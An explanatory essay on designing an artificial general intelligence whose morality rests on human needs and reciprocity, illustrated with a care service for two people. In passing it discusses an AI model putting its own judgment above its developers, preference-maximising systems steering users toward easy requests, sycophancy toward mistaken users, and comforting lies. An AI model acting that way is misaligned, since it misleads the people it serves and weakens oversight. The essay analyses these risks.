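# Designing an artificial general intelligence to adopt a humanist morality based on human needs and reciprocity

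## What the proposal asks for and the ideas it rests on

The proposal is to give an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person, a humanist morality. Its values would be based on human needs, so it would look after people because there are things they cannot do without. Its rule of conduct would be reciprocity, which means returning benefit for benefit and treating others as one could accept being treated.

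The idea has no founding text. Philosophers have written about needs, humanist organisations about ethics without religion, engineers about motivation in machines, and biologists and game theorists about cooperation. People who sketch a morality for an AGI draw on this work to different degrees. Nobody has built such a morality into an AGI-level system. The work so far consists of arguments, designs on paper and experiments on less capable systems.

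Suppose an AGI runs the care services for two people, Ana and Ben. It books carers, orders medicines, arranges transport, and decides who gets a visit when there are too few for both. Ana is in poor health. Ben is physically well but may go days without talking to anyone. Both depend on the AGI, but neither could check its reasoning. Most of the difficulties appear even in this small case.

### Values and rules

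Alignment is the general problem of getting an AI system to reflect human values and act in people's interests. Value specification is the part of alignment that involves stating what the system should value, in a form that engineers can program or train. "Look after Ana and Ben" doesn't specify what looking after someone involves, who judges whether it has happened, or what the system should do when visiting one means not visiting the other. Engineers can write a score for the system to maximise, train it on examples of good conduct, or train it on principles written in ordinary prose. A score can omit something that matters, and examples can fit several values equally well, so that nobody knows which one the system learned until it meets a case unlike the examples.

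Rules can fail in situations their writers did not consider, though giving a machine rules looks simpler than giving it a morality. The rule "never cancel a nursing visit" protects Ana well enough on most days. But suppose a carer is off sick, Ben has stopped answering his telephone, and the only person free to knock on his door is the nurse who is due to give Ana a routine check. Under the rule, the nurse goes to Ana, because whoever wrote it was thinking about her health and had no view about Ben. A machine with a morality would hold the reason behind the rule, roughly that people come to serious harm when certain things are missing, and could apply that reason to Ben as well.

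A machine that acts on reasons can also conclude that its instructions are wrong, and AI companies disagree about whether to accept this drawback. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them on a document it calls a constitution, which describes at length the values it wants Claude to have. In Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO*, Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, is alarmed by the constitution's statement that Anthropic wants Claude to "feel free to act as a conscientious objector and refuse to help us". Suleyman fears that a machine trained this way could come to put its own preferences above those of its developers, or of people generally.

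Suleyman would start with containment, which means setting boundaries on a system and enforcing them. In a January 2026 post, covered in NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control*, he argued that alignment without enforceable limits is little more than "asking nicely". He has a point, because a morality can dispose a system to behave well but can't stop it from behaving badly. Yet in his own essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he asks how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and admits that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer. Containment may fail, and what happens then would depend on the system's values. His argument is a reason not to rely on a morality alone, but only a weak argument against giving the system one.

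### What makes a morality humanist

Humanist morality derives right and wrong from human need and interest, without appeal to religious authority. The wording comes from a sentence in the American Humanist Association's *Humanism and Its Aspirations*, the 2003 statement also known as Humanist Manifesto III: "Ethical values are derived from human need and interest as tested by experience." There were two earlier manifestos. Raymond Bragg wrote most of the first, in 1933, and according to The Pluralism Project's *Humanist Manifesto*, he and his 34 co-signers still described humanism as a "religious movement" that would transcend the older supernatural systems. Paul Kurtz and Edwin H. Wilson updated the text in 1973, adding passages on racism, birth control and weapons of mass destruction.

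The 2003 sentence has gaps as a specification for a machine. It lists "need" and "interest" side by side without ranking them. Ben needs some human company and also has an interest in finding a better chess partner, and a care service with few visits to give would have to distinguish the two. "Tested by experience" raises another difficulty. The Association holds that values are "subject to change as our knowledge and understandings advance", so a machine whose values were fixed when its training ended would fall short of humanism, but one that revised its values by itself would be frightening. The Association was writing about people, who test and revise their values together, and it did not have to settle who does the testing when the agent is an AGI.

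In the surrounding sentences, the Association wrote that humanists ground values in human welfare and extend them to the global ecosystem and beyond, so "humanist" does not mean that only humans count. Humanists also treat each person as having inherent worth and dignity, which is a reason not to give up on Ana because her care is expensive. They hope for a world of "mutual care and concern", which is the closest the manifesto comes to reciprocity. That phrase describes how people might live with one another, so the machine's designers would have to argue for extending it to a machine.

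*Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas, 2022) applies the word "humanistic" to AI directly. John Tasioulas, a philosopher who directs the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, begins by describing a view he opposes. He reads the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* as saying that the right act is whichever one maximises the fulfilment of human preferences. That would be an unusually simple value specification: predict what people prefer, add it up, and pick the act with the highest total. Tasioulas suspects that most leading figures in AI hold something close to this view by default.

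Tasioulas thinks the objections to the preference-based theory are fatal. Adding up preferences doesn't protect the individual, since a large enough crowd of bloodthirsty Romans can outweigh the wish of a few Christians to stay alive. Preferences can also come from prejudice, false information or people's adjustment to oppressive circumstances. After two years alone, Ben may sincerely say he would rather not have visitors, perhaps because he has made a similar adjustment, but a machine that only maximises stated preferences need not investigate why. Tasioulas grants that some philosophers defend versions of the theory modified to handle such cases, but he complains that Russell hardly acknowledges how contested it is.

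His replacement begins with pluralism. He holds that well-being has several elements, including achievement, understanding, friendship and play, and that morality has several components, such as justice, fairness and charity. These values are often incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks every option against every other. Teaching may be a better career than surgery for someone, yet there may be no single best career for them, only a few good ones, none worse than the rest. He criticises Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein on these grounds for treating bail decisions as predictions of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend, which leaves out the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependants. If an hour of nursing for Ana and an hour of company for Ben are incommensurable past some point, a formula that always ranks one above the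 other is more precise than the values allow.

Tasioulas also cares about how a decision is made, as well as how good it is. For a cancer diagnosis, accuracy may be nearly all that matters, whether it comes from a doctor or a program. But in criminal sentencing, a robot judge might be less biased and less erratic than a human one, and the defendant would still lose what Tasioulas identifies as the ideal of reciprocity among fellow citizens. A machine can't share in human solidarity, and people can't hold it accountable as they can a human judge.

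The remaining element is participation. Tasioulas holds that well-being lies in successful engagement with valuable pursuits, so a government that put a happiness drug in the water supply would make people content without giving them well-being. He similarly argues that if automation replaced jobs, a basic income would not by itself replace what people get from taking part in work. This reasoning counts against a machine that fills Ben's evenings with agreeable artificial chat and records his loneliness as solved. Participation also has a political side. Tasioulas objects that corporate, bureaucratic and political elites now decide which values go into AI systems, with little democratic control. The same objection applies to a needs-based design, because somebody has to decide which needs to include.

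Tasioulas's views only partly support a needs-based AGI. He warns against looking for a single master concept in AI ethics. He has trustworthiness and human rights in mind, but the same argument would apply to need if a designer made it the only thing that counted. His remark about judges is a bigger problem for a reciprocal AGI, because he treats reciprocity as something that citizens share with one another and that excludes machines. He was also writing mainly about narrow AI, systems that perform limited tasks such as recognising faces. He doubted that AGI would emerge in any foreseeable time frame, and thought that talk of it often distracted people from nearer problems. By late 2025 Suleyman was writing that everyone in AI seemed to be talking about superintelligence, which does not refute Tasioulas but does make the question of AGI harder to put off.

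### Microsoft's different use of the word

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance, and Microsoft has said since November 2025 that it is working towards a "humanist" kind. An agreement with OpenAI had barred the company from pursuing its own AGI research until the two renegotiated (Fortune, 2025). Suleyman then formed a superintelligence team and published his essay. By humanist superintelligence he means very advanced AI that always works in the service of people, tends to be specific to one domain, and stays "subordinate" and "controllable". His main example is a diagnostic system that, by Microsoft's figures, solved 85% of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s published case challenges, compared with about 20% at most for human doctors. Ana might be glad of such a system, but it would not decide whether she or Ben gets the last visit of the day.

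Microsoft came closer to a moral document on 14 September 2026, when Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a six-week consultation on a draft code of conduct for its models. The company promises models "grounded in human needs, under human control, and shaped by human direction". According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the code comes first, then the policies of the business that operates the model, then the user's instructions. Neither operator nor user can override the absolute constraints or the requirements of human control. A model must accept interruption, correction and shutdown. Within those limits, it must weigh the likelihood, severity and reversibility of a harm against what is lost by refusing a legitimate request. Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the code. It plans to publish a revised version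 later in 2026 and use that version from 2027.

Microsoft's humanism overlaps somewhat with a needs-based morality, and its phrase about human needs has some substance. But Microsoft uses "humanist" mostly to mean that humans are in charge, whereas the American Humanist Association uses it to describe where values come from. Microsoft is also not aiming for a general intelligence. The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models* quotes the company as willing to compromise on "ultimate generality, autonomy or capability" for the sake of safety. Business Day's *Microsoft seeks public input on AI code of conduct* (2026) reports that the company rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or have rights, and sums up its position as "People matter more than AI". One contributor to the forum LessWrong, in a post that discusses Suleyman's essay, *towards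 humanist superintelligence*, compared the plan to making slaves of machines. Whether the comparison is fair depends on whether the machines are the kind of beings that can be enslaved, but the critic has noticed that the plan doesn't include reciprocity.

### Three claims that come apart

Proposals for a humanist AGI often conflate three claims: that the AGI should serve human needs, that it should have human-like drives, and that it should treat people reciprocally. Drives are internal states that push it to act until some condition is met, as hunger pushes a person to eat. The claims are probably conflated because a decent person has all three traits, but an engineer can choose to build any one of them into an AGI without the others.

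Microsoft's position is that AIs should only serve people. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) writes that AIs have no "innate preferences or underlying motivations", and he wants them to stay that way. On this plan, a care service keeps Ana's medicines and Ben's visits coming without wanting anything, and Ana and Ben owe it nothing.

A machine might have drives without the rest, such as one to keep its power supply up and another for company. These drives would give it no reason to care about Ana. It might talk to Ben all day, because conversation satisfies its own drive, and leave Ana's prescription until tomorrow. If electricity ran short, it would compete with both of them for it. Someone may still hope that a machine with needs of its own would understand human needs better, but that is a separate argument that needs its own evidence.

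Reciprocity by itself fails in a different way. A machine that returned favours and kept its bargains but ignored need would be fair in a sense, but it would run a terrible care service. Ben is fit enough to help it by reporting faults and trying out the new booking system, so he gets prompt service in return. Ana is too ill to offer much, so she gets little back.

The separation is less clean for one form of reciprocity. Paying back a benefit requires only that the machine can tell benefit from harm. Treating others as one could accept being treated seems to require more, because a machine with nothing at stake could accept any treatment, so the test would rule nothing out. A defender can reply that the machine should imagine itself in Ana's position, with her illness and her dependence on the next visit, and ask what it could accept there. That works without giving the machine any drives.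 But the answer then depends mostly on Ana's needs, so a designer who takes this route must say what she needs before saying what reciprocity demands.

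## Human needs as the basis of morality

People use the word "need" for very different things, and some claims of need are incomplete without a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the examples of Mary, who needs a hat to avoid sunburn, and an arsonist, who needs a match to start a fire. Whether anyone has a reason to help them depends on the purpose. The political philosopher Brian Barry concluded that all claims of need work like this. In his view, only the purposes matter morally, so need doesn't deserve special treatment.

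David Wiggins, a British philosopher, replied that "need" also has a categorical sense, in which the purpose is part of the meaning. People need something in this sense if they must have it to avoid harm. If someone says that a baby needs its nappy changed, it would be bizarre to ask what for. Barry accepted that the purpose is obvious in such cases, but thought that all of the need's moral force still came from the purpose. The dispute matters less to a designer than it did to Wiggins and Barry, because a machine that attends to what people must have to avoid serious harm has a fixed purpose, whether or not that purpose is part of the word's meaning.

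### An exact definition

Suppose Ana has type 1 diabetes, so her body makes almost no insulin and she plainly needs some tomorrow. *To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) reconstructs Wiggins's definition of need in terms of the futures that could realistically follow from today. On this definition, Ana needs the insulin because there is some later time at which she is unharmed in at least one of these futures, but only in ones where she had it.

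Colton accepts the link between need and harm but finds faults in the definition that would matter if a machine applied it literally. Someone stranded in a desert at sunset, in shorts and a T-shirt, needs warm clothes. He also needs a large campfire, and would say he needs a dune buggy. But he could survive with any one of these, so none of them features in every future where he is unharmed, and the definition recognises only a very general need for warmth or a way out. The definition also handles time badly. A dental patient will be free of pain tomorrow only if she skips her appointment, so the definition implies that she needs to skip it. Vaccines and helmets don't count as needs because people often escape harm without them. Anything that is true in every possible future does count, even if it benefits nobody.

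Colton's repair is to compare what would happen if the person got the thing with what would happen if she didn't. She needs it if her life would fall further short of some minimum quality without it. If the comparison uses the expected quality of her life, it also covers protection against danger. How much counts as a need depends on the minimum. Colton thinks that in ordinary speech the minimum is a life that is going well, whereas philosophers writing about justice usually set it lower. At the higher level, Ben might well need the better chess partner he hopes for. An AGI with too few carers has reason to use the lower level. At that level, a person needs whatever she must have to avoid serious harm or a serious danger of it, whether or not she wants it.

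Wanting, unlike needing, depends on belief. Ana may want a herbal tea because she thinks it lowers blood sugar, but on Wiggins's account she can't need it for that reason unless it does. A preference is a ranking, so Ana can prefer one brand of insulin to another without needing that particular brand. Interests include more than needs. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished welfare interests, such as health and emotional stability, from a person's further aims, which would include Ben's hopes for his chess. A drive pushes a person to act, but it can be absent even when a need is urgent. Someone breathing carbon monoxide needs fresh air at once but may only feel sleepy.

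### Insulin, a craving and unwanted company

Insulin is the easy case, but the care service must still know more than that Ana is diabetic. Philosophers distinguish a dispositional need, which she has every day, from an occurrent need, which she has only when she lacks insulin. Once she has had the right dose, her dispositional need is no reason to inject her again, and a second dose could kill her.

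An addict who says he needs a fix will certainly suffer without one. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that a need arising only from what someone happens to desire has no more claim on other people than the desire itself. He took more seriously those desires that people can't help having and whose frustration harms them, and a craving may be one of these. Colton's comparison helps because it covers more than the addict's next few hours. If another dose would leave him worse off over the following months, he doesn't need it. He does need relief from withdrawal, which a doctor might provide with a substitute drug. Stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous, so he may need a dose today as part of getting off them.

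Frankfurt contrasted an unwilling addict, who wishes he didn't have the craving, with a willing addict, who is content to have it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes the unwilling addict's condition as an internal unfreedom that is bad from the addict's own point of view. A machine that inferred preferences from purchases would see the same pattern in both men and might supply both with the drug. It could learn of the difference by asking them. But if the drug is doing both men the same damage, they have the same need to stop, even though only the unwilling addict wants to.

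Ben says he wants no company. This is evidence about whether he needs it but doesn't settle the question, which depends on how his life would go with and without company. Some people live alone contentedly for decades. If Ben sleeps well, keeps up his chess and has someone to call in an emergency, he may have no unmet need for visits. If he has stopped cooking and no longer answers the telephone, he probably has one. The care service has to infer from data which is true. A definition of need can't replace that inference, but it can at least stop the service from treating "Ben doesn't want visitors" and "Ben doesn't need visitors" as the same finding.

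### From a fact to an obligation

Ana's need for insulin is a fact about her body, but the claim that someone ought to bring it to her is a moral one, and philosophers since David Hume have doubted that an "ought" can follow from facts alone. A need doesn't give others a reason to help just by being a need, since an arsonist's need for a match gives nobody a reason to help. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John has a migraine and needs a painkiller, which seems enough to give a bystander a reason to hand him one. That reason must also depend on something else, probably an unstated premise that serious harm to a person is worth preventing.

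A designer can state openly the premise that human welfare matters and build it into the system. The objection that morality can't be deduced from biology is then correct but does little to weaken the approach, which doesn't depend on that deduction. Facts about human needs show who would be harmed, and the premise makes that harm a reason to act. Humanists should have no trouble accepting the premise, since the humanist manifesto already takes human welfare as its starting point.

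Likewise, the fact that people want something doesn't by itself show that a machine ought to provide it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, covers how to satisfy preferences but not which preferences people ought to have.

The premise doesn't settle who has to act. Some philosophers think that a threat to someone's life or physical safety creates duties even for strangers, whereas a need for love or moral support creates duties only for people already connected to that person. Kimberley Brownlee disagrees, arguing that the need for social contact is basic enough to create a general duty to associate with people who lack it when nobody else has a special responsibility for them. The care service doesn't have to take a side because it is already responsible for Ben, but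 an AGI serving a whole country would have to.

### The main lists

In 1943 the American psychologist Abraham Maslow gave the most famous account of what people need. He ordered needs from food and other bodily needs, through safety, love and esteem, to self-actualisation, which means becoming what one is capable of being. He thought people generally turn to the higher needs once they have more or less met the lower ones, though he allowed for exceptions.

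Louis Tay and Ed Diener, also psychologists, tested the ordering in 2011 using Gallup World Poll surveys of 60,865 people in 123 countries from 2005 to 2010. The surveys asked about six needs (food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy), as well as how people rated their lives overall and their recent positive and negative feelings. People tended to meet the basic needs first, but meeting a need was associated with greater well-being largely regardless of whether they had met the others. Life ratings were most closely associated with basic needs, and positive feelings with social support and respect. These are correlations between self-reports, so they can't show that meeting a need caused the greater well-being. But they are evidence against designing a machine to ignore Ana's friendships until it has perfected her diet.

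In 1986, the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef published a list of nine needs, which he did not rank except to put survival first. His more useful contribution was to separate needs from satisfiers, the particular ways of meeting them. Food and shelter, for example, are satisfiers of the need for subsistence. He thought that needs are few and much the same in every culture, while satisfiers vary enormously. A satisfier can serve several needs at once, as breastfeeding gives a baby nourishment, protection and affection. Pseudo-satisfiers give a false sense that a need has been met. An evening of pleasant conversation with an AI might be one, depending on how it affects the person over time.

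The distinction also deals with Colton's stranded traveller. He needs to escape the cold, and the clothes, the campfire and the dune buggy are satisfiers, any of which would meet that need. A machine that confused needs with satisfiers might keep searching for clothes when a dune buggy was already available.

In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough tried to derive needs from an account of harm. They understood serious harm mainly as damage to a person's ability to take part in social life. They derived two basic needs from this, physical health and autonomy, because people must be reasonably well and able to make choices and act on them to take part in any society. Under these two needs they listed 11 intermediate needs, including adequate food and water, housing, health care, economic security and significant relationships with other people.

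The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which deals only with psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness. Autonomy here means acting willingly, with a sense that one's actions are one's own. It doesn't require managing without help, so a person who depends on a nurse every day can still have autonomy if they endorse the arrangement.

| List | Needs | Order |
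|---|---|---|
| Maslow | Bodily needs, safety, love and belonging, esteem, self-actualisation | Lower needs generally come first |
| Max-Neef | Subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, leisure, creation, identity, freedom | None beyond survival |
| Doyal and Gough | Physical health, autonomy | Basic needs, with 11 intermediate needs serving them |
| Self-determination theory | Autonomy, competence, relatedness | None |

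The choice of list affects how much Ben's loneliness counts. Self-determination theory treats relatedness as a need in its own right, and Maslow and Max-Neef do the same for affection. In Doyal and Gough's theory, relationships matter because health and autonomy suffer without them, so a machine following it would have less reason to help Ben if he were miserable but still healthy and capable. The choice makes little difference to Ana, because every list that deals with the body includes her insulin or a need that requires it.

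### Whether the lists are culturally partial

These lists were written mostly by Western academics, and a sceptic will suspect that they recorded what people like themselves cared about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this worry with a deliberately extreme contrast. Members of a Bedouin tribe may say they need camels and good copies of the Koran, while young New Yorkers say they need fast internet and reliable trains. What people claim to need also changes over time. Refrigerators and computers were once luxuries, so perhaps a need is only a desire that society now expects to satisfy.

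Max-Neef's distinction between needs and satisfiers answers much of this objection. Camels and trains can both be satisfiers for getting to work and seeing family, and the same need can require a new satisfier when circumstances change. If a hospital takes bookings only online, Ana may come to serious harm without the internet, though her grandmother would not have, but the internet is a new satisfier for Ana rather than a new basic need.

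Kate Soper identified a weakness in this answer in *A Theory of Human Need*, her response to Doyal and Gough's book. Relativists seldom deny that everyone needs to avoid serious harm, but they object when someone claims to know exactly what this requires or prescribes satisfiers for everybody. So the more a theorist falls back on general goals that no one disputes, the less guidance the theory gives policymakers. This problem is acute for an AGI, because "preserve Ben's autonomy" does not specify what it should do.

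In *Thinking About Human Need*, Doyal argues that relativists need a universal account of need to defend their own views. They prefer pluralism to dictatorship, presumably because people flourish under it, but they can't explain what flourishing is without such an account. Nor can they account for the harm that a culture does to its own vulnerable members in the name of purity. This is a good reason to want a standard that applies across cultures, but it gives no special support to Doyal and Gough's own list and doesn't settle which satisfiers a designer should use. It is sensible for designers to debate a short general list in public, and for people to choose the satisfiers locally and be able to change them.

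### An evolutionary foundation

Roger Dearnaley looks for the common standard in biology. He proposes that the makers of an advanced AI that is trying to learn human values should refer it to evolutionary psychology, the study of how natural selection shaped behaviour, if it asks what "human values" means. Human values would then be the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have as social animals. He considers this a better starting point than Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Evolutionary psychology is at least an existing science with testable hypotheses, whereas nobody knows whether extrapolating humanity's wishes would produce a single answer.

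This is another reason to expect a needs-based morality to overlap between cultures, since people everywhere belong to one species with much the same evolved needs. It also offers an explanation of how people go wrong. For example, a taste for sugar and fat helped people when both were scarce but now contributes to diabetes. Dearnaley admits that much of the science consists of plausible stories that are hard to test, and that evolved intuitions rank only some outcomes. They rule out killing everyone but don't settle how to trade individual freedom against social cohesion.

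The main risk is confusing what people evolved to want with what they need. Dearnaley's examples of human values include flowers, seashores and temperatures of about 24°C, which are pleasant, but few people would be seriously harmed by lacking a seashore. People may also have evolved to seek dominance and favour their own group, and critics object that deriving values from evolution would include these tendencies. Dearnaley replies that intelligent people also reflect on their instincts and override those that no longer serve them. Where an instinct conflicts with the modern environment, he would have the AI discuss with people what they would want on reflection.

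By that stage the choice depends on reflection, which needs a criterion, and harm is a better one than evolutionary origin. Thirst and the craving for sugar both evolved, but only ignoring thirst harms people. Evolution can suggest what belongs on a list of needs, but whether something belongs there depends on what happens to people who go without it. The theory also does not supply the missing "ought". Dearnaley acknowledges this, and only describes human values and gives practical advice to readers who want humanity to survive.

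### Why not simply use preferences?

Few researchers in AI alignment begin with needs. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, 2026) started from four heavily cited papers, gathered 576 that cite them from 2016 to 2024, and kept 94 in which human values were a central concern. By their count, 79% neither define nor describe values, and 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. The two team members who rated each paper agreed 85.5% of the time about whether it treated values as preferences or principles, but only 75.1% about whether it defined value. On the second question their average kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.22, so the 79% figure is less reliable than the 82%. The sample also leans towards preferences, since three of the four starting papers are about training models on human feedback. Even so,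 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues independently describe preferences as the field's default.

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers from a model and pick the better one. A scoring model learns to predict their picks, and developers then train the original model to produce answers that score highly. The method relies on an assumption about how people choose, most commonly that the probability of someone making choice c is proportional to exp(β × E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the value the person expects from the choice and β measures how reliably people choose what they value most. When β is zero, people choose at random, and as β grows they almost always take the option they value most. If Ben turns down ten visits in a row, a machine using this assumption will infer that he places little value on visits. Depression might explain the refusals better,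 but because the formula treats all mistakes as random, it can't account for mistakes that consistently run in one direction.

One argument against basing morality on preferences, which Tasioulas shares with Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, is that people adjust their wants to their circumstances. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that satisfying the preferences people would have if they were better informed works only when the problem is a lack of information. If Ben refuses a visit because he has mistaken the visitor for a salesman, the machine can correct him. But if two years of isolation have changed what he wants, he isn't missing any fact, and his old and new preferences are equally well informed. Ana's need for insulin, by contrast, doesn't shrink when the supply is unreliable.

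Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, apply a similar argument to whole societies. They cite a survey in which roughly nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting jobs through personal connections was common, and they call such behaviour a rational adaptation to bad institutions. An AI that learned from this behaviour would help preserve those institutions. The survey result only loosely supports the argument, because someone can report a practice while hating it. They also cite more relevant figures on bribery, with fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon saying that taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable.

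A system can also create the preferences it then satisfies. Suppose designers score the care service at each moment by R(s, c), where s is the state of the world and c is what the user is asking for. A service that maximises its total score over many months gains by steering people towards requests that are easy to fulfil. It could score perfectly by leading Ben to ask for very little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues derive this incentive from the structure of the score, so it doesn't depend on ill will in the machine. A related but milder problem already occurs in practice. Kazeev and Phan cite research showing that models trained for approval learn to agree with users who are wrong.

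Talking someone out of a need is harder, but a machine could create one. If Ben came to rely on the service for all his conversation, he might suffer serious harm when it stopped, so he would need it under the definition. Needs are a better basis here only if the designers count making someone dependent as a harm in itself.

Preferences are also a poor guide to urgency. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if people and the system serving them all obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and the system follows every unanimous preference, it must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. For Ana and Ben, that sum is U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x), where each person's weight is the same for every outcome x. So if watching a chess final and eating a meal would satisfy Ben equally, the system must count them equally, even if he hasn't eaten for two days.

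Utilities based on preferences usually reflect how urgent a need is, as a defender of preferences can point out, because hungry people want food very badly. But they don't reflect urgency for people who have adapted to going without, people too depressed to want much, or an enthusiast who would starve for his hobby. These are among the people whose needs a care service most has to judge correctly.

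Even if these arguments show that preferences make a poor foundation, they don't establish that needs make a good one, and the critics recommend other alternatives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake helps negotiate. They think developers partly do this already, because the people who rate answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than report what they personally like. Kazeev and Phan fear that people with bad values would negotiate bad standards. They propose a fixed minimum standard, under which AI must be competent while staying accurate, honest and lawful, and would let cultures differ beyond that.

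Both alternatives seem to rely on needs when the job is care. A good carer notices what Ana and Ben can't do without, so anyone writing standards for the role would have to say what that is. Kazeev and Phan judge competence by outcomes and let the user's goal determine which outcome counts. If Ben's only goal were to be left alone, a service could be competent by that measure even if he stopped eating. A carer also has duties, such as keeping confidences, that are hard to derive from needs, so needs work better as the core of the role's standards than as a replacement for them. Preferences still matter a great deal too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept them for narrow matters such as groceries and travel, and much of the choice between satisfiers is similarly narrow.

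### Who decides what Ben needs

If Ben doesn't have the final say on what he needs, a machine whose reasoning he can't check may end up deciding for him. The philosopher James Griffin imagined scholars who could have either a library extension or exercise equipment. The equipment would serve their health, which is a need, while the extension would serve only their aims. Yet it would be odd to insist on the equipment when the scholars prefer the library.

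Under a strict definition of need, the scholars in this example don't need a rowing machine, because they can go for a walk and won't come to serious harm without one. Ana does need the insulin she refuses, and the service would be wrong to record otherwise. But a person can need something without others being entitled to impose it, as doctors already recognise when a competent adult refuses treatment. Autonomy is itself a need in Doyal and Gough's theory and in self-determination theory, so forcing the insulin on her would also do harm. Her need gives the service a reason to explain the danger, find out why she is refusing, and offer another satisfier, perhaps a pump if she has come to dread injections.

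Help can be excessive even when people are free to refuse it. Adam Smith, in praising commerce, said he thought nothing corrupted the mind so much as dependency. Self-determination theory, which counts competence as a basic need, supports a milder version of this claim. If the service takes over Ben's shopping, cooking and correspondence because it does them better, it may leave him with nothing he is good at.

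Deception is a subtler danger. Kazeev and Phan point out that a system rewarded for good outcomes would learn that comforting falsehoods often work. Patients with inflated confidence in a treatment are more likely to keep taking it. They propose making honesty a constraint on everything the system does, so that it never weighs a lie against the good the lie might do. The service could describe Ana's prognosis gently, but it couldn't give her a falsely optimistic one. A needs-based design would have to adopt this rule or something like it, because the idea of need doesn't by itself rule out a lie that makes Ana healthier.

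The case for needs still contains a conflict. It holds partly that deprivation can shape what people want, but a machine built on that premise could dismiss any refusal as the product of deprivation. Designers could require evidence about the particular person before the machine discounts a refusal, for instance that Ben used to enjoy visitors and has been getting worse since they stopped coming. Even with such evidence, they could limit the service to asking again or suggesting a chess club instead of a visit. Ben might then stay lonelier than he has to be, but he could still refuse visitors.

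## Representing what people need

To help Ben, the care service must keep a record of how he is doing, in a form it can update and calculate with. The simplest version is a list of needs with a few numbers attached to each.

### Levels, set points and shortfalls

Designers could start from any of the published lists of needs, or from a shorter one that people have debated in public. For each person i and each need k, the service stores a level Lᵢₖ, which is how well the person is doing now, and a set point Sᵢₖ, the level at which they require nothing more. The shortfall is the distance between the two:

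Dᵢₖ = max(0, Sᵢₖ − Lᵢₖ)

The "max" means that a surplus counts as zero shortfall. If Ben has more company than he needs, the extra can't cancel out a lack of food. All these numbers describe Ana and Ben. The service has no shortfall when Ben is hungry, so storing his doesn't give it a drive of its own.

The service also requires a table of satisfiers, in which Eᵢⱼₖ is the change that satisfier j makes to person i's level of need k. With invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 10, Ben's part of the record might look like this:

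| | Nourishment | Company | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's level | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| His set point | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| His shortfall | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Effect of a delivered meal | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| Effect of a shared lunch | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| Effect of an evening at a chess club | 0 | +2 | +1 |

A delivered meal removes Ben's shortfall in nourishment but doesn't reduce his shortfall in company. A shared lunch leaves a shortfall of 1 in both. The delivered meal also lowers his competence a little, because he didn't cook it. One delivery does no harm, since his competence starts above its set point, but a second would bring it below.

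The effects can't all be fixed numbers. A second dose of insulin could kill Ana, so E has to depend on her present condition as well as on who she is.

Care workers already keep cruder records of this kind. The Camberwell Assessment of Need for the Elderly covers 24 areas, including food, mobility, money and company. An assessor gathers the views of the older person, a carer and a health professional, then rates each area as no need, a met need or an unmet need. *Needs in Nursing Homes and Their Relation with Cognitive and Functional Decline* (Ferreira, Dias and Fernandes, 2016) reports these ratings for 175 residents of three Portuguese nursing homes. Nobody had an unmet need for food, but 73% had one for daytime activities and 41% for company.

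Unlike the shortfall, these ratings distinguish people who need no help from people whose needs are met by the help they receive. A resident who walks unaided and one who gets about safely with a carer's help both have a shortfall of zero in mobility, but only the second would develop a shortfall if the carer left. Ferreira and colleagues blur this distinction when their table puts every resident under "no need" for accommodation, while their text describes them all as receiving adequate help with it. A care service should record which satisfiers are maintaining each level, or it might stop delivering Ana's insulin because her blood sugar is good.

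### The case for needs-aware AI

Soheil Human and Ryan Watkins (2022) made the main argument for building needs into AI systems. They call the dominant kind of AI "needs-blind" because needs are not among the inputs to its calculations. It may help people meet a need, but usually as a by-product. They blame this partly on commercial pressure, which rewards companies for serving wants. They also complain that advocates of human-centred AI promise to serve human needs without defining them, and seem to assume that developers will recognise other people's needs by talking to them or watching them. Human and Watkins argue that development economists tried that approach in poor countries and it didn't work.

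Their article is four years old, but the complaint persists. Kazeev and Phan cite research in which people readily took personal advice from AI assistants but ended up no better off. They want providers to give users the option of at least one mode that optimises for long-term well-being.

Human and Watkins define a need as something necessary for a system's well-being or proper functioning. Their example is the difference between the nutrition a person must have to stay well and the nutrition she has now, which is the same idea as the shortfall. Like Max-Neef, they distinguish needs from satisfiers. They also attribute needs to organisations and societies, but a humanist design could record only people's needs and treat the care company's solvency as something that helps to meet them.

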